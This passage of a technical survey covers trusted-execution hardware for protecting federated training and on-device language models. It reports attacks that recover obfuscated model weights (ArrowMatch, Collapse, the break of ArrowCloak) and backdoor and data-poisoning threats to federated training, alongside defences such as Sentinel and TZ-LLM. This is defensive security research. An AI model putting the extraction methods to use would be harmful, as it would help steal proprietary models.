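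PPFL can also start from a public model, freeze its early layers and train only the last few inside the TEE. This added less than 7% to processor time. If the trained layers stay in the TEE, participants never see the weights learned from private data, so this version protects the model as well, much as TEESlice later did.

### Shielding only some layers

*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) presents GradSec, a system designed to reduce the overhead by protecting only the layers that an attack depends on. GradSec is meant to protect users from malware that reads a phone's memory during training. It also has to keep the training pictures in TrustZone's encrypted storage, because the malware could otherwise copy them directly.

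An attacker can obtain a layer's gradient by subtracting its old weights from its new ones, or by following the calculations that produce the gradient. GradSec therefore hides each protected layer's weights, input, output and error signal. Ait Messaoud and colleagues measured GradSec's overhead on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, with a five-layer version of LeNet.

| Attack | Layers in the TEE | Success of the attack, without and with GradSec | Extra training time | Secure memory |
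|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a picture | Second | Recognisable picture; blurred picture | 20% | 0.57 MB |
| Membership inference | Fifth | AUC 0.95; 0.85 | 212% | 0.70 MB |
| Property inference | Two adjacent layers, which change between rounds | AUC 0.99; 0.78 | 58% | Up to 1.69 MB |

DarkneTZ could protect only consecutive layers, so it had to protect layers two to five to defend against both image reconstruction and membership inference. GradSec protects only layers two and five, which takes 8% less time and 30% less secure memory.

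Property inference attacks use gradients from many training rounds, so GradSec changes which layers it protects during training to leave gaps in the gradients an attacker can collect. This worked better than protecting the same layers throughout. When layers two to five were always in the TEE, the attack's AUC was 0.85 and training took 266% longer.

The protection is still weak. An AUC of 0.78 or 0.85 is far better than guessing, and PPFL reduced property inference to about 0.5 in its own tests. Ait Messaoud and colleagues also tested an attacker who made little effort to replace the hidden gradients. They deleted these gradients from the attacker's data and, for property inference, filled the gaps with averages. An attacker who trained substitutes for the hidden layers might do better.

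The large overhead of protecting the fifth layer may be easier to reduce, because reserving secure memory for the layer's 76,800 weights took 4.7 of the 6.9 seconds of training.

GradSec leaves most of the model's layers exposed at any time, and a participant could collect the others as the protected layers change, so it does not keep the model secret. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) describes *Pelta*, which hides selected weights to try to stop participants from using the shared model's gradients to design adversarial inputs.

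### Proving that a device really trained

A second group of designs uses TEEs to show the server how a device produced its update, because keeping the update secret does not ensure that the device followed the training procedure.

The most direct way to protect federated training on a device is to run the whole training program in a TEE and attest to it. Intel's OpenFL is designed to do this with SGX enclaves on participants' machines, as Daly and colleagues explain. A TEE on the server checks what code ran in each enclave before accepting its update. The enclaves are also meant to hide the model's weights from the machines' owners.

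This version of OpenFL cannot be used on phones, which have no SGX. TrustZone lacks a standard form of remote attestation, but Ait Messaoud and colleagues suggest adding one with a separate security chip or with software from other research projects.

An approach that takes less computation, from 2020, is to train outside the TEE and repeat part of the work inside it. If the TEE repeats a randomly chosen tenth of the training steps, a participant who fakes one step will probably escape detection, but one who fakes 20 has only a $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, chance of escaping. This check can catch a participant who skips much of the training, but it could miss a single harmful step.

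Sentinel, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, runs all the training outside the TEE and uses the TEE to keep a record of it.

1. The organiser adds instructions to the training program that report each important jump in the code and each use of important data.
2. At the start of a round, the server sends the device the model and a new random number, which prevents the device from reusing an old report.
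3. While the device trains, a recorder in the TEE logs the path through the code. It also checks that the learning rate and the loaded dataset do not change, and that the weights change only when they should.
4. The TEE signs a hash of the log, the update and the random number.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the log with the expected course of training. It discards the update if they do not match.

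On a Raspberry Pi 5, this increased training time by 9–20% and memory use by less than 1%. Each report was between 2 and 119 KB. The server needed less than 7 milliseconds to check one, so it could check reports from 500 devices in under four seconds. Sentinel reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks to 0% in all eight tests, and accuracy stayed close to that of plain averaging.

The perfect score is less impressive because the attacks were all of the two kinds Sentinel was built to detect: those that redirect the program to malicious code and those that overwrite data Sentinel is monitoring.

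Sentinel's more important limit is that its trusted computing base includes the privileged software that controls access to ordinary memory. It can catch an intruder who exploits a bug in the training program, but a phone's owner who has taken over the operating system could interfere with the recorder's input. Sentinel was designed for settings such as military sensors, where the organiser trusts the device's owner but worries about intruders. It also leaves the model and the user's data in ordinary memory, so it protects only the integrity of the update.

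### Honest code and poisoned data

Attestation can show that the right program processed the data, but not that the data was correct. If a participant labels pictures of stop signs as speed limit signs, the program will compute an update that teaches the model this mistake. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) notes that running the training code in a TEE hinders model poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies the update, but does not prevent data poisoning. Sentinel's check on the dataset has the same gap, because it can detect changes made after the program has loaded the data but not those made earlier.

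Attesting to the collection of the data as well is a partial remedy. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* proposes this for small embedded devices, with a proof that connects a sensor's raw reading to the update computed from it. This prevents a participant from substituting a file of invented readings. But someone could still hold a lighter under a temperature sensor, and the device would correctly report the heat. The approach offers even less protection for keyboard data, because a person who types nonsense is still using the phone in the normal way.

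Attestation can still make data poisoning harder. If the attested program caps the size of each update, an attacker with one phone can move the average only slightly, and would need many genuine devices to move it further. The cap would be especially useful with secure aggregation, which prevents the server from checking the size of individual updates.

### Why phones do not use these designs

None of these systems is known to have run at scale on consumer phones. Mo and colleagues simulated many participants by running one development board repeatedly. They also hard-coded the encryption keys, so they did not have to distribute keys to millions of devices. GradSec and Sentinel ran on Raspberry Pis, and OpenFL requires a processor with SGX.

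Google used Android attestation to admit only genuine devices and apps to federated training. This is the closest that ordinary phones have come to attested training, but it verifies what is installed on a phone, not how the phone computed a particular update.

Practical limits have kept phones from going further. Phone makers usually decide which programs may run in TrustZone, so an app developer cannot simply put a training program there. The secure memory is often only a few megabytes, and all the designs tested on small devices trained on the main processor without help from an NPU. Even PPFL's largest test network was tiny compared with the models that run on phones today, and a full pass through its layers took six hours.

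## Disguising the weights of language models, 2024 to 2026

TEESlice cannot protect a finished model, so since 2024 many researchers have turned to weight obfuscation. They disguise the weights before an untrusted chip computes with them, so that only the TEE can recover the true result. SOTER and ShadowNet had already tried this on other types of network, and the newer schemes apply it to transformers, the type behind nearly all language models.

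Papers on this subject usually write the input on the left, so a layer computes $XW$. Each row of $X$ represents one token, and each column of $W$ holds the weights that produce one number in each token's output. The TEE disguises $W$ as $\widetilde W$ and gives $\widetilde W$ to the device's GPU or NPU, which computes $X\widetilde W$. The TEE then converts the result into $XW$. This saves time only if the conversion takes much less work than multiplying $X$ by $W$.

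### Why a fully random mask is useless

The most secure disguise would add a random number to every weight. Suppose a weight is 3, the mask is 40 and the input is 5. The chip receives 43 and returns $5 \times 43 = 215$. The TEE subtracts the mask's contribution, $5 \times 40 = 200$, and gets 15, the right answer. But it has done one multiplication in order to avoid one multiplication. For a whole layer with a random mask $R$,

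$$X(W + R) - XR = XW$$

$R$ has as many entries as $W$, so computing $XR$ takes as much work as computing $XW$, and offloading the layer saves the TEE no work. The masks would also take up as much secure memory as the weights.

Slalom avoided this problem by masking the input, which let the TEE compute the mask's contribution in advance. When the mask is on the weights, its contribution depends on what the user types, so the TEE cannot compute it beforehand.

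Practical schemes therefore use masks and rearrangements with a regular pattern, which the TEE can undo with little computation. Li and colleagues warned in 2024 that such disguises give weaker confidentiality than one-time pads. It was unclear whether the pattern would reveal enough to rebuild the model.

### Four cheap disguises

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes use only four basic operations. The table's last column gives figures for one token in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, where computing $XW$ directly takes about 16.8 million multiplications.

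| Disguise | What the chip receives | How the TEE recovers $XW$ | Work for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask $S$, which changes a few weights | $W + S$ | Subtracts $XS$ | 168,000 multiplications if $S$ changes 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask $L = AB^{\mathsf T}$, the product of two narrow tables | $W + AB^{\mathsf T}$ | Subtracts $(XA)B^{\mathsf T}$ | 33,000 multiplications if the tables are 4 columns wide |
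| Column reordering $\Pi$ | $W\Pi$ | Moves the columns of the result back | No arithmetic |
| Column scaling $D$ | $WD$ | Divides each column of the result by its factor | 4,096 divisions |

The width of the narrow tables is the mask's rank, $r$. A low-rank mask changes every weight, so it looks as thorough as a random one. But it takes little computation to remove, because each of its columns is a weighted sum of the same $r$ columns of $A$.

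NNSplitter (2023) uses a sparse mask that alters about 0.002% of the weights. TSQP (2025) uses column scaling to protect models with quantised weights. It keeps the scales in the TEE and trains the weights to look less like those of the original public model.

Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed the low-rank mask in *LoRO* (2025) after finding a statistical weakness in earlier schemes. They report that inference with LoRO took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for running the model inside the TEE. The method needs no retraining and does not reduce accuracy. In their tests, an attacker's copy of the model was no better than one made with black-box access.

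### TransLinkGuard and the cost of fresh noise

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) protects transformers by reordering their weights. Suppose a layer has two weights, 2 and 5, and the input is (3, 4). The correct output is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 5 = 26$. If the company swaps the weights, the same input gives the wrong output, $3 \times 5 + 4 \times 2 = 23$. The TEE swaps the inputs to match, supplying (4, 3), and the output is 26 again. Each transformer layer has its own secret order, so a copied model produces nonsense without the TEE.

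The TEE cannot rearrange the numbers without masking them, because the phone's owner could compare them before and after and work out the order. It therefore masks the numbers with a one-time pad $m$, as Slalom does, before the chip multiplies them by the next table of weights, $W_3$. The TEE then subtracts the pad's contribution, $mW_3$, and puts the result in the order the following layer expects.

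As in TEESlice, each new pad requires another full multiplication, $mW_3$. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured how long this takes on a server with SGX. With fresh pads, Llama-3-8B took 187 seconds to produce the first token of its answer to a 128-token prompt. They also tried a shortcut. The TEE stores ten noise patterns together with their contributions and makes each new pad by mixing the ten in random proportions. This reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds.

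The shortcut breaks the rule that a one-time pad must be new each time. Suppose the TEE has a single noise pattern, (1, 2), and adds a random multiple of it to the secret numbers (3, 1). With a multiple of 5 the result is (8, 11), and with a multiple of 7 it is (10, 15). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second always cancels the noise, so both results give 5, the same as the secret numbers. In Llama-3-8B the pad covers 14,336 numbers, and ten patterns leave 14,326 independent combinations free of noise.

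In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed in simulation that this was enough to recover the secret orders and then the exact weights. Their copy of Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Recovering the secrets of one layer took about six minutes, and about 100 minutes in a model with 405 billion weights. Storing more patterns slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

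This result does not depend on knowing a public base model, so it is more general than the others in this section. However, the attacker must submit more than 14,000 chosen inputs to the TEE for each layer of the 8-billion-weight model. A TEE that checked where its inputs came from might block the attack. The checks would also need fresh randomness, because Saini and colleagues defeated the integrity tests in SOTER and TSQP, which create test questions by mixing items from a fixed set.

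The attack applies to TransLinkGuard only if the TEE reuses noise. A company could instead compute fresh pads on its own servers and send them to the phone, as TEESlice allows. For Llama-3-8B, the pads' contributions alone would be about half a megabyte per token, or half a gigabyte for a thousand tokens. *MirageNet* (2026) also uses precomputed terms to remove its pads, so its security also depends on using each pad only once.

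### Columns keep their direction

Even with perfect pads, TransLinkGuard has another weakness. A column of weights is a list of numbers, so it has a direction, like an arrow on a map. If a scheme moves the column (3, 4) to another position in the table and doubles it, the chip receives (6, 8), which still points the same way.

As with ShadowNet's shuffled filters, this matters when a company has adapted a public model, because its columns still point almost the same way as the public ones. Suppose the public model contains the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −3). The usual measure of how closely two columns agree in direction is the cosine of the angle between them,

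$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Between (6, 8) and (3.1, 3.9) it is 0.9996, and between (6, 8) and (4, −3) it is 0. The disguised column evidently belongs with the first. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, and unrelated columns of that length are usually close to a right angle apart, so the correct match stands out clearly.

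In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into an attack called ArrowMatch and tested it against five schemes on four transformer models. Copies made with ArrowMatch were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made with black-box access. Copies made from the undisguised weights were 1.70 times as accurate, so the disguises made almost no difference.

The same paper proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It picks a secret column $v$ and adds a different multiple of it to each column $w_i$ of the weights:

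$$\bar w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers. The scheme then shuffles the columns. To undo the mask, the TEE computes $Xv$ once and subtracts the right multiple of $Xv$ from each column of the result. On a machine with SGX, ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than running the whole model inside the enclave. The ArrowMatch attack did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than against a fully shielded model.

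### The break of ArrowCloak

ArrowCloak hides the direction of each column but uses the same $v$ for all of them. Suppose $v$ is (0, 0, 1). Doubling the column (3, 4, 1) and adding 10 times $v$ gives (6, 8, 12). Adding 25 times $v$ to another column, (4, −3, 2), gives (4, −3, 27). The results look little like the originals, but both have a large third coordinate. Ignoring that coordinate leaves (6, 8) and (4, −3), which point the same way as (3, 4) and (4, −3) in the originals. In a real model $v$ does not line up with one coordinate, but standard methods can still find a direction that hundreds of columns share.

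*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) used this to undo ArrowCloak on six combinations of model and task. The attack recovered the positions of at least 99.92% of the columns. Copies of three classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. Copies of two image generators were less exact but kept the main subject of the pictures. The attack needed only the public model and one set of disguised weights, with no queries to the protected model. On BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, it took under 12 seconds.

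Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that ArrowCloak is secure by rewriting the task of recovering the weights to resemble learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues point out that this does not show the task is hard, because a hard problem can have easy cases. Factoring large numbers is hard in general, for example, but factoring $2^{1000}$ is easy. A proof of security would have to show the reverse, that anybody who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors.

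The argument also treats the difference between the public and private models as random error. In learning with errors, the error is independent of the other numbers in the problem, but in ArrowCloak the error and those other numbers come from the same private weights. When Liu and colleagues built a model whose differences had the required bell-shaped distribution, they still recovered 99.9% of the column positions.

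An obvious improvement is to use more than one secret column, which raises the rank of the mask. Liu and colleagues tested this on a BERT-base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original and how much arithmetic the TEE needs to remove the mask.

| Rank of the mask | Agreement with the original | TEE's work, as a share of running the protected layers itself |
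|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% is about what guessing would achieve, so a mask of rank 512 protects the model. But the TEE must then do as much arithmetic as it would to run the layers without help, which is also the problem with a fully random mask. At rank 256 the TEE does half that arithmetic, but the copy is still considerably better than chance.

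### The general form and the Collapse study

Zhou and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether a better combination of the four disguises could succeed. They proved that however a designer combines them, the result has the form

$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)D\Pi$$

This is because repeating or rearranging the operations produces nothing new. Two successive reorderings are equivalent to one, and the sum of two sparse masks is another sparse mask. Scaling the columns of a low-rank mask does not change its rank. ArrowCloak, for instance, is $(W + L)D\Pi$, where $L$ has rank 1.

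Each part of the formula leaves something exposed. $D$ rescales columns and $\Pi$ reorders them, but neither mixes them, so every original column still has a counterpart in $\widetilde W$. $S$ changes so few weights that a column's direction barely changes. $L$ changes all the weights, but only along $r$ directions, so in a table with 768 rows, a mask of rank 2 leaves 766 directions untouched. Making $S$ denser or raising the rank of $L$ would hide more, but removing the mask would then take more computation.

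Many schemes change their secret numbers regularly to give an attacker less time to work them out. Zhou and colleagues found that this can make the weights easier to recover. Suppose the column of weights (3, 4, 1) appears first with a mask on its third number, as (3, 4, 11), and later with a mask on its first, as (9, 4, 1). Someone who knows which number each mask affects can combine the unmasked numbers to recover the whole column. In practice, the attacker has to infer which numbers are masked from the disguised weights, and several versions make this possible because the weights stay the same while the masks change.

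Their attack, Collapse, uses these leaks. They tested it on ten combinations of model and task, using four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, three language tasks and one image task. The attacker also had labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training set. The table shows the average accuracy of the copies.

| Scheme | Form of the disguise | Average accuracy of the copy |
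|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | $W + S$ | 90.5% |
| LoRO | $W + L$ | 90.6% |
| TSQP | $WD$ | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | $W\Pi$ | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | $(W + L)D\Pi$ | 90.3% |
| All four disguises | $(W + S + L)D\Pi$ | 90.0% |
| Open weights | $W$ | 91.1% |
| Black-box access | Nothing exposed | 62.5% |

None of the 60 copies scored more than three percentage points below the result with open weights. Combining all four disguises lowered the attacker's score by about half a point compared with the simplest schemes.

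The disguises did work against a less careful attacker. Copies that started from the unmodified disguised weights averaged only about 40%, worse than copies made without any weights. The TransLinkGuard paper had tested this kind of attacker, which helps explain why its results looked so good.

As in the 2023 benchmark, the black-box figure is probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve. On the film review task, the black-box copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 51.2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But a stronger black-box attack would not make the disguises look better, because the copies made from disguised weights were already almost as good as the originals.

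All the tasks in the study involve choosing from a fixed list of answers, so Zhou and colleagues did not measure how well a copy writes text. Their largest model is about half the size of the ones that Apple and Microsoft put on devices. Neither limitation gives much reason to expect the schemes to protect larger models better, since the leaks come from the algebra, and a mask of a given rank covers an even smaller share of the directions in a larger table.

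### What the attacks assume

ArrowMatch, Collapse and the break of ArrowCloak all rely on knowing the public model from which the company started. When Liu and colleagues compared disguised GPT-2 weights with that exact model, they matched every column. When they used an independently trained version of GPT-2 instead, they matched 0.09% of the columns, and the resulting copy was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

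A scheme like ArrowCloak might therefore protect a model that a company trained from scratch and never published, such as Apple's, at least from these three attacks. Gemini Nano 4 is closer to the vulnerable case because its base models are public. Nobody has published a test of how much further training would stop the columns from matching.

The number of disguised copies an attacker needs depends on the scheme. One was enough to undo ArrowCloak, because its mask covers a single direction and the weights' component in that direction can be approximated well from the public model. Collapse uses at least four versions to remove low-rank masks exactly. This part of the attack would not work if the TEE never changed its secrets, but schemes that only reorder or scale columns would still be vulnerable to ArrowMatch.

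All of these attacks leave the TEE intact, so even a flawless TEE would not prevent them. The device's owner learns the weights from data that the scheme deliberately places outside the TEE, either by following the scheme's rules or, in the February attack, by submitting unusual inputs.

### A proposed repair

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes columns. For example, it might replace the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3) with their sum, (7, 1), and with the first plus twice the second, (11, −2). Neither new column points in the same direction as either original. Twice the first new column minus the second gives (3, 4), and the second minus the first gives (4, −3), so the TEE can undo the mixing with little computation by performing the same subtractions on the chip's output.

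The full scheme mixes rows as well as columns:

$$\widetilde W = M_X^{-1}(W + S + L)M_W$$

$M_X$ and $M_W$ are mixing matrices whose entries are almost all zero, as are the entries of their inverses. The TEE multiplies the input by $M_X$ to cancel $M_X^{-1}$, sends it to the chip, and then removes $M_W$ and the masks from the result. An earlier scheme, GroupCover, also mixed columns, but in larger groups, so the TEE had to do more work to undo the mixing. It grouped columns by similarity, which might let an attacker guess the groups from the public model.

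Against the new scheme, Collapse's copies averaged 62.2% accuracy and black-box copies averaged 62.4% across the same nine tests. On the film review task, the copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 66.9%, almost 16 points above its black-box counterpart, while several others scored below theirs.

These results show only that an attack designed for the old disguises fails against the new one. Zhou and colleagues did not try an attack adapted to the mixing tables, and they state that they do not claim universal security. In 2025, ArrowCloak likewise resisted the attack that its designers had aimed at earlier schemes, but it was broken about a year later.

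In a prototype, the new scheme took about as long as ArrowCloak to run one block of BERT-base (903 milliseconds against 923). The GPU's work took less than 5 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest was spent moving data and recovering results in the TEE. The prototype was written in Python and not built for speed, but its timings suggest that counting multiplications understates how long these schemes take in practice.

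*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma, that schemes with security guarantees are slow and fast ones are insecure, and proposes another way to obfuscate the weights. Designers can avoid the dilemma if the accelerator can work on the real weights under the TEE's protection, as in the TrustZone system that Wang and colleagues built for phones.

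## Bringing the accelerator inside the protected area, from 2021

Weight obfuscation leaks because the accelerator is outside the TEE and can receive the weights only in obfuscated form. The alternative is to bring the accelerator under the TEE's protection while it runs the model. It can then compute with the real weights at close to full speed, and the phone's owner sees only the outputs. The developer does not have to retrain the model, and knowing the public model it came from no longer helps an attacker.

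TrustZone can, in principle, bring an accelerator inside the protected area. It can mark a device as secure, so only the secure world can operate it, and let that device read secure memory. Phones rarely use this feature for accelerators, for several practical reasons.

### Why the accelerator stays outside

The software that operates an accelerator, called its driver, is large. Wang and colleagues estimate that the driver for one NPU from the Chinese chip company Rockchip, together with the parts of Linux it depends on, has over 60,000 lines of code. The TEE operating system they used has 17,000. Moving the driver and those parts of Linux into the secure world would more than quadruple the code there, and a bug in any of it might expose payment keys as well as the model. Chip makers also write these drivers for Linux or Android, not for TrustZone's specialised operating systems.

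Other apps also need the NPU, for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. A phone could have one driver inside the TEE and another outside it, and pass the NPU between them, but restarting the Rockchip driver takes 32 milliseconds. Switching to the TEE and back for every token would take 64 milliseconds each time, limiting the phone to about 15 tokens a second however fast the NPU was.

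Memory is the third obstacle. TrustZone's memory controller can protect only eight regions, and each must be contiguous. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights needs about 8 GB, and today's phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving 8 GB permanently would keep other apps from using it even when the model is idle. Allocating it only when needed is hard because free memory becomes fragmented after a phone has been running for a while.

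### Reserving the chip or borrowing it

In *SecDeep*, Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2021) gave the TEE sole control of a development board's GPU from startup, so the ordinary operating system could not operate it. To limit the trusted code, they divided Arm's neural network software according to whether the code needs the actual data. Code that does the arithmetic needs the real values, so it runs in the TEE. Code that sets up a layer needs only the size of the input, so it can run on the ordinary side with an encrypted stand-in of the same size. This reduced the trusted part of the software from 232,000 lines to about 1,000.

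SecDeep ran models 16 to 172 times faster than the main processor alone, though three to five times slower than an unprotected GPU. It protects the user's data and the integrity of the model but does not keep the weights secret. Liu and colleagues assumed the model might be public and left it in ordinary memory, where the phone's owner could copy it. Reserving the GPU would also be impractical on a phone, which needs it to draw the screen.

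*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lets the protected and ordinary sides share one GPU. It leaves the whole driver on the ordinary side, because the driver can allocate memory and schedule tasks without reading the data. Before a protected task starts, a small trusted component blocks the ordinary side's access to the GPU's controls and the task's memory, then decrypts the data. The GPU runs only that task. Afterwards, the component encrypts the result and returns the GPU to the ordinary side. StrongBox needed 1,366 lines of trusted code, compared with 30,000 for the driver, and slowed a set of benchmarks by 4.70% to 15.26%.

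StrongBox can protect any data that a GPU task uses, which could include a model's weights. Its main drawback, as *ASGARD* points out, is that it requires changes to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm chip. App developers cannot change the monitor, and a mistake in it would endanger the whole device. Wang and colleagues add that StrongBox reserves its secure memory permanently and does not protect the integrity of the software that runs the model.

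Another design, GPUReplay, records the commands that the driver sends to the GPU and replays them inside the TEE, so the TEE does not need most of the driver. This takes very little code, but the TEE can run only tasks recorded beforehand.

### ASGARD and the protected virtual machine

*ASGARD* avoids TrustZone's restrictions by putting the model in a protected virtual machine. It extends pKVM, a small hypervisor for Android. On a phone with pKVM, Android itself runs in a virtual machine, and the hypervisor controls which memory each virtual machine can access.

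The hypervisor keeps Android out of protected memory with a second set of address tables. Android's own tables convert an app's addresses into what would normally be physical addresses, and the hypervisor's tables convert those into the real ones. If the hypervisor leaves a page out of its tables for Android, Android has no way to address that page. A unit called an IOMMU applies similar tables to devices that read memory directly. The protected pages can be anywhere in memory, so the limit of eight unbroken regions does not apply.

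ASGARD builds on a version of pKVM that left every device with Android. It adds a way to lend the NPU to a virtual machine.

1. While the phone starts up, the hypervisor takes control of the IOMMU and of the function that resets the NPU.
2. The phone starts a virtual machine containing Linux and the chip maker's unmodified NPU driver. The machine boots only if the phone is locked to its maker's software and the company that owns the model has signed the contents.
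3. The virtual machine identifies itself to the company through attestation, and the company sends the model. The machine encrypts the model for storage with a key that remains the same each time it starts.
4. To run the model, the virtual machine calls the hypervisor, which gives it sole access to the NPU and lets the NPU read its memory.
5. The virtual machine returns the answer without confidence scores. The hypervisor resets the NPU, which erases any leftover data, before Android can use it again.

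This added about 2,200 lines of code to a 12,000-line hypervisor. The virtual machine is much bigger. It took up 17.4 MB even after the designers removed everything they could, whereas the TrustZone operating systems on two older phones took up 1.5 MB and 0.2 MB. A bug in the virtual machine's copy of Linux could expose the model, although the hypervisor should keep the damage from spreading to the rest of the phone.

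The main cause of slowdown is interrupts, the signals that a device sends when it needs attention. Android handles these, so each one switches control from the virtual machine to Android and back, and delivery takes 3.7 times as long as usual. Many models include operations that the NPU cannot do, and each of these can cause an interrupt while the main processor takes over. ASGARD reorders the calculation to group these operations where the model allows it. The table gives the results for six models on a board with a Rockchip NPU.

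| Model | Exits from the virtual machine, before and after grouping | Extra time compared with no protection, before and after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1; 1 | 1.39%; same |
| InceptionV3 | 10; 10 | 2.62%; same |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13; 2 | 3.47%; −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18; 10 | 2.11%; 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26; 16 | 15.16%; 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38; 20 | 33.88%; 3.26% |

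One model ran slightly faster with protection than without, presumably because the unprotected version did not benefit from the grouping. In a separate test that included handing over the NPU, MobileNetV1 took 2.01% longer than without protection. It ran 4.3 times faster than under a simulated version of ShadowNet, which disguised and restored data at every linear layer.

All six models are small, and the virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory, so these results do not establish how well ASGARD would run a language model with billions of weights. Letting Android handle the interrupts may also be a weakness. Android could falsely signal that the NPU had finished, and the virtual machine would continue with incomplete results. If those results were ones, multiplying them by the next layer's weights could pass the weights through unchanged. The ASGARD paper considers it hard to steal a whole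 model this way, because the numbers still have to go through the remaining layers, and suggests that the hypervisor could check the interrupts.

### TZ-LLM and a three-minute wait

Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM specifically for language models, using TrustZone. They considered protecting memory with a second set of address tables, as pKVM does, but found that this slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and up to 9.8%, even when those apps were not using the model. A phone that runs Android under pKVM presumably already has much of this slowdown.

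In a simple baseline design, the TEE loads the model afresh for each request and runs it on the main processor. With Llama-3-8B and a 512-token prompt, the TEE took 11.6 seconds to get ready. Preparing the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing a contiguous block of memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Reading the weights from flash storage accounts for most of the rest. The main processor then took 164 seconds to read the prompt, so a user would wait almost three minutes for the first token.

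The NPU can process the same prompt in about 13 seconds. Once the TEE can use the NPU, the 11.6 seconds of preparation would be nearly half of the remaining wait, so TZ-LLM has to reduce both preparation time and prompt-processing time.

### Loading the weights in the order of use

For each part of a language model, TZ-LLM has to clear some of the phone's memory, read the encrypted weights, decrypt them and do the computation. A language model normally goes through its layers in the same order every time, so TZ-LLM starts computing as soon as the first weights are ready and prepares the later ones while it computes.

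Suppose a model has 32 layers and each of these four steps takes 0.1 seconds per layer. Doing all the steps one after another would take $32 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 12.8$ seconds. If the steps overlap, the first layer takes 0.4 seconds and another layer finishes every 0.1 seconds after that, for a total of $(32 + 3) \times 0.1 = 3.5$ seconds.

The real saving is smaller because the main processor clears the memory, decrypts the weights and does part of the computation, so these jobs compete for its time. TZ-LLM gives priority to any computation that is ready, and then to preparing whichever weights the model will need soonest. It also divides long preparation jobs into short pieces so it can interrupt them. In tests, the resulting wait was at most 10.4% longer than the theoretical minimum for any schedule.

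TZ-LLM gets its contiguous memory from a region that Linux lets apps use only for data it can move elsewhere. It takes over this region from one end, a block at a time. The encrypted weights go from flash storage straight into the newly cleared block. The TEE then extends its protected region to cover the block before it decrypts the weights, so the ordinary side never has access to the unencrypted weights.

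When the model finishes its answer, the TEE can return the memory in reverse order as other apps need it. The memory it keeps is still one unbroken stretch and contains the first layers, which the next request will need first.

An attacker may control the ordinary operating system, which still controls the storage and supplies the memory. The TEE therefore checks that each new block adjoins the previous one, and it uses checksums to detect altered weights.

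### A driver in two parts

TZ-LLM also splits the NPU's driver in two. To run a job, a driver has to set up the job's memory, start the NPU and respond when the NPU signals that it has finished. TZ-LLM puts the code for these tasks, about 1,000 lines, in the TEE. The ordinary driver continues to manage the job queue, the power supply and the chip's speed, none of which requires access to the weights.

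1. The TEE prepares a job in secure memory and puts an empty placeholder in the ordinary driver's queue.
2. When the placeholder reaches the front, the ordinary driver hands the NPU to the TEE.
3. The TEE blocks the ordinary side from the NPU's controls and waits for any job that is still running to finish. Then it allows the NPU to read secure memory.
4. The TEE confirms that it prepared this job, that the job has not run before and that it is next in the sequence. It then starts the job.
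5. When the job finishes, the TEE returns the NPU, and the ordinary driver moves on to the next item in the queue.

The order within the third step is essential because, if the TEE opened secure memory first, a job that an attacker had started earlier could copy the weights out. A hostile operating system can still keep the TEE's jobs from being scheduled, but this only stops the model from producing output.

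The 1,000 lines cover only the driver. The model's owner must also trust the TEE operating system, the encryption library and llama.cpp, the open-source program that runs the model. A flaw in llama.cpp could expose the weights even if the driver had none.

### What TZ-LLM costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small board with a Rockchip NPU. The prompts came from UltraChat (conversations), PersonaChat (summaries of chats) and DroidTask (instructions for operating a phone's apps).

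| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TEE design | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected system that also loads the weights for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected system with the weights already in memory, PersonaChat and DroidTask | 8.1–21.2% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
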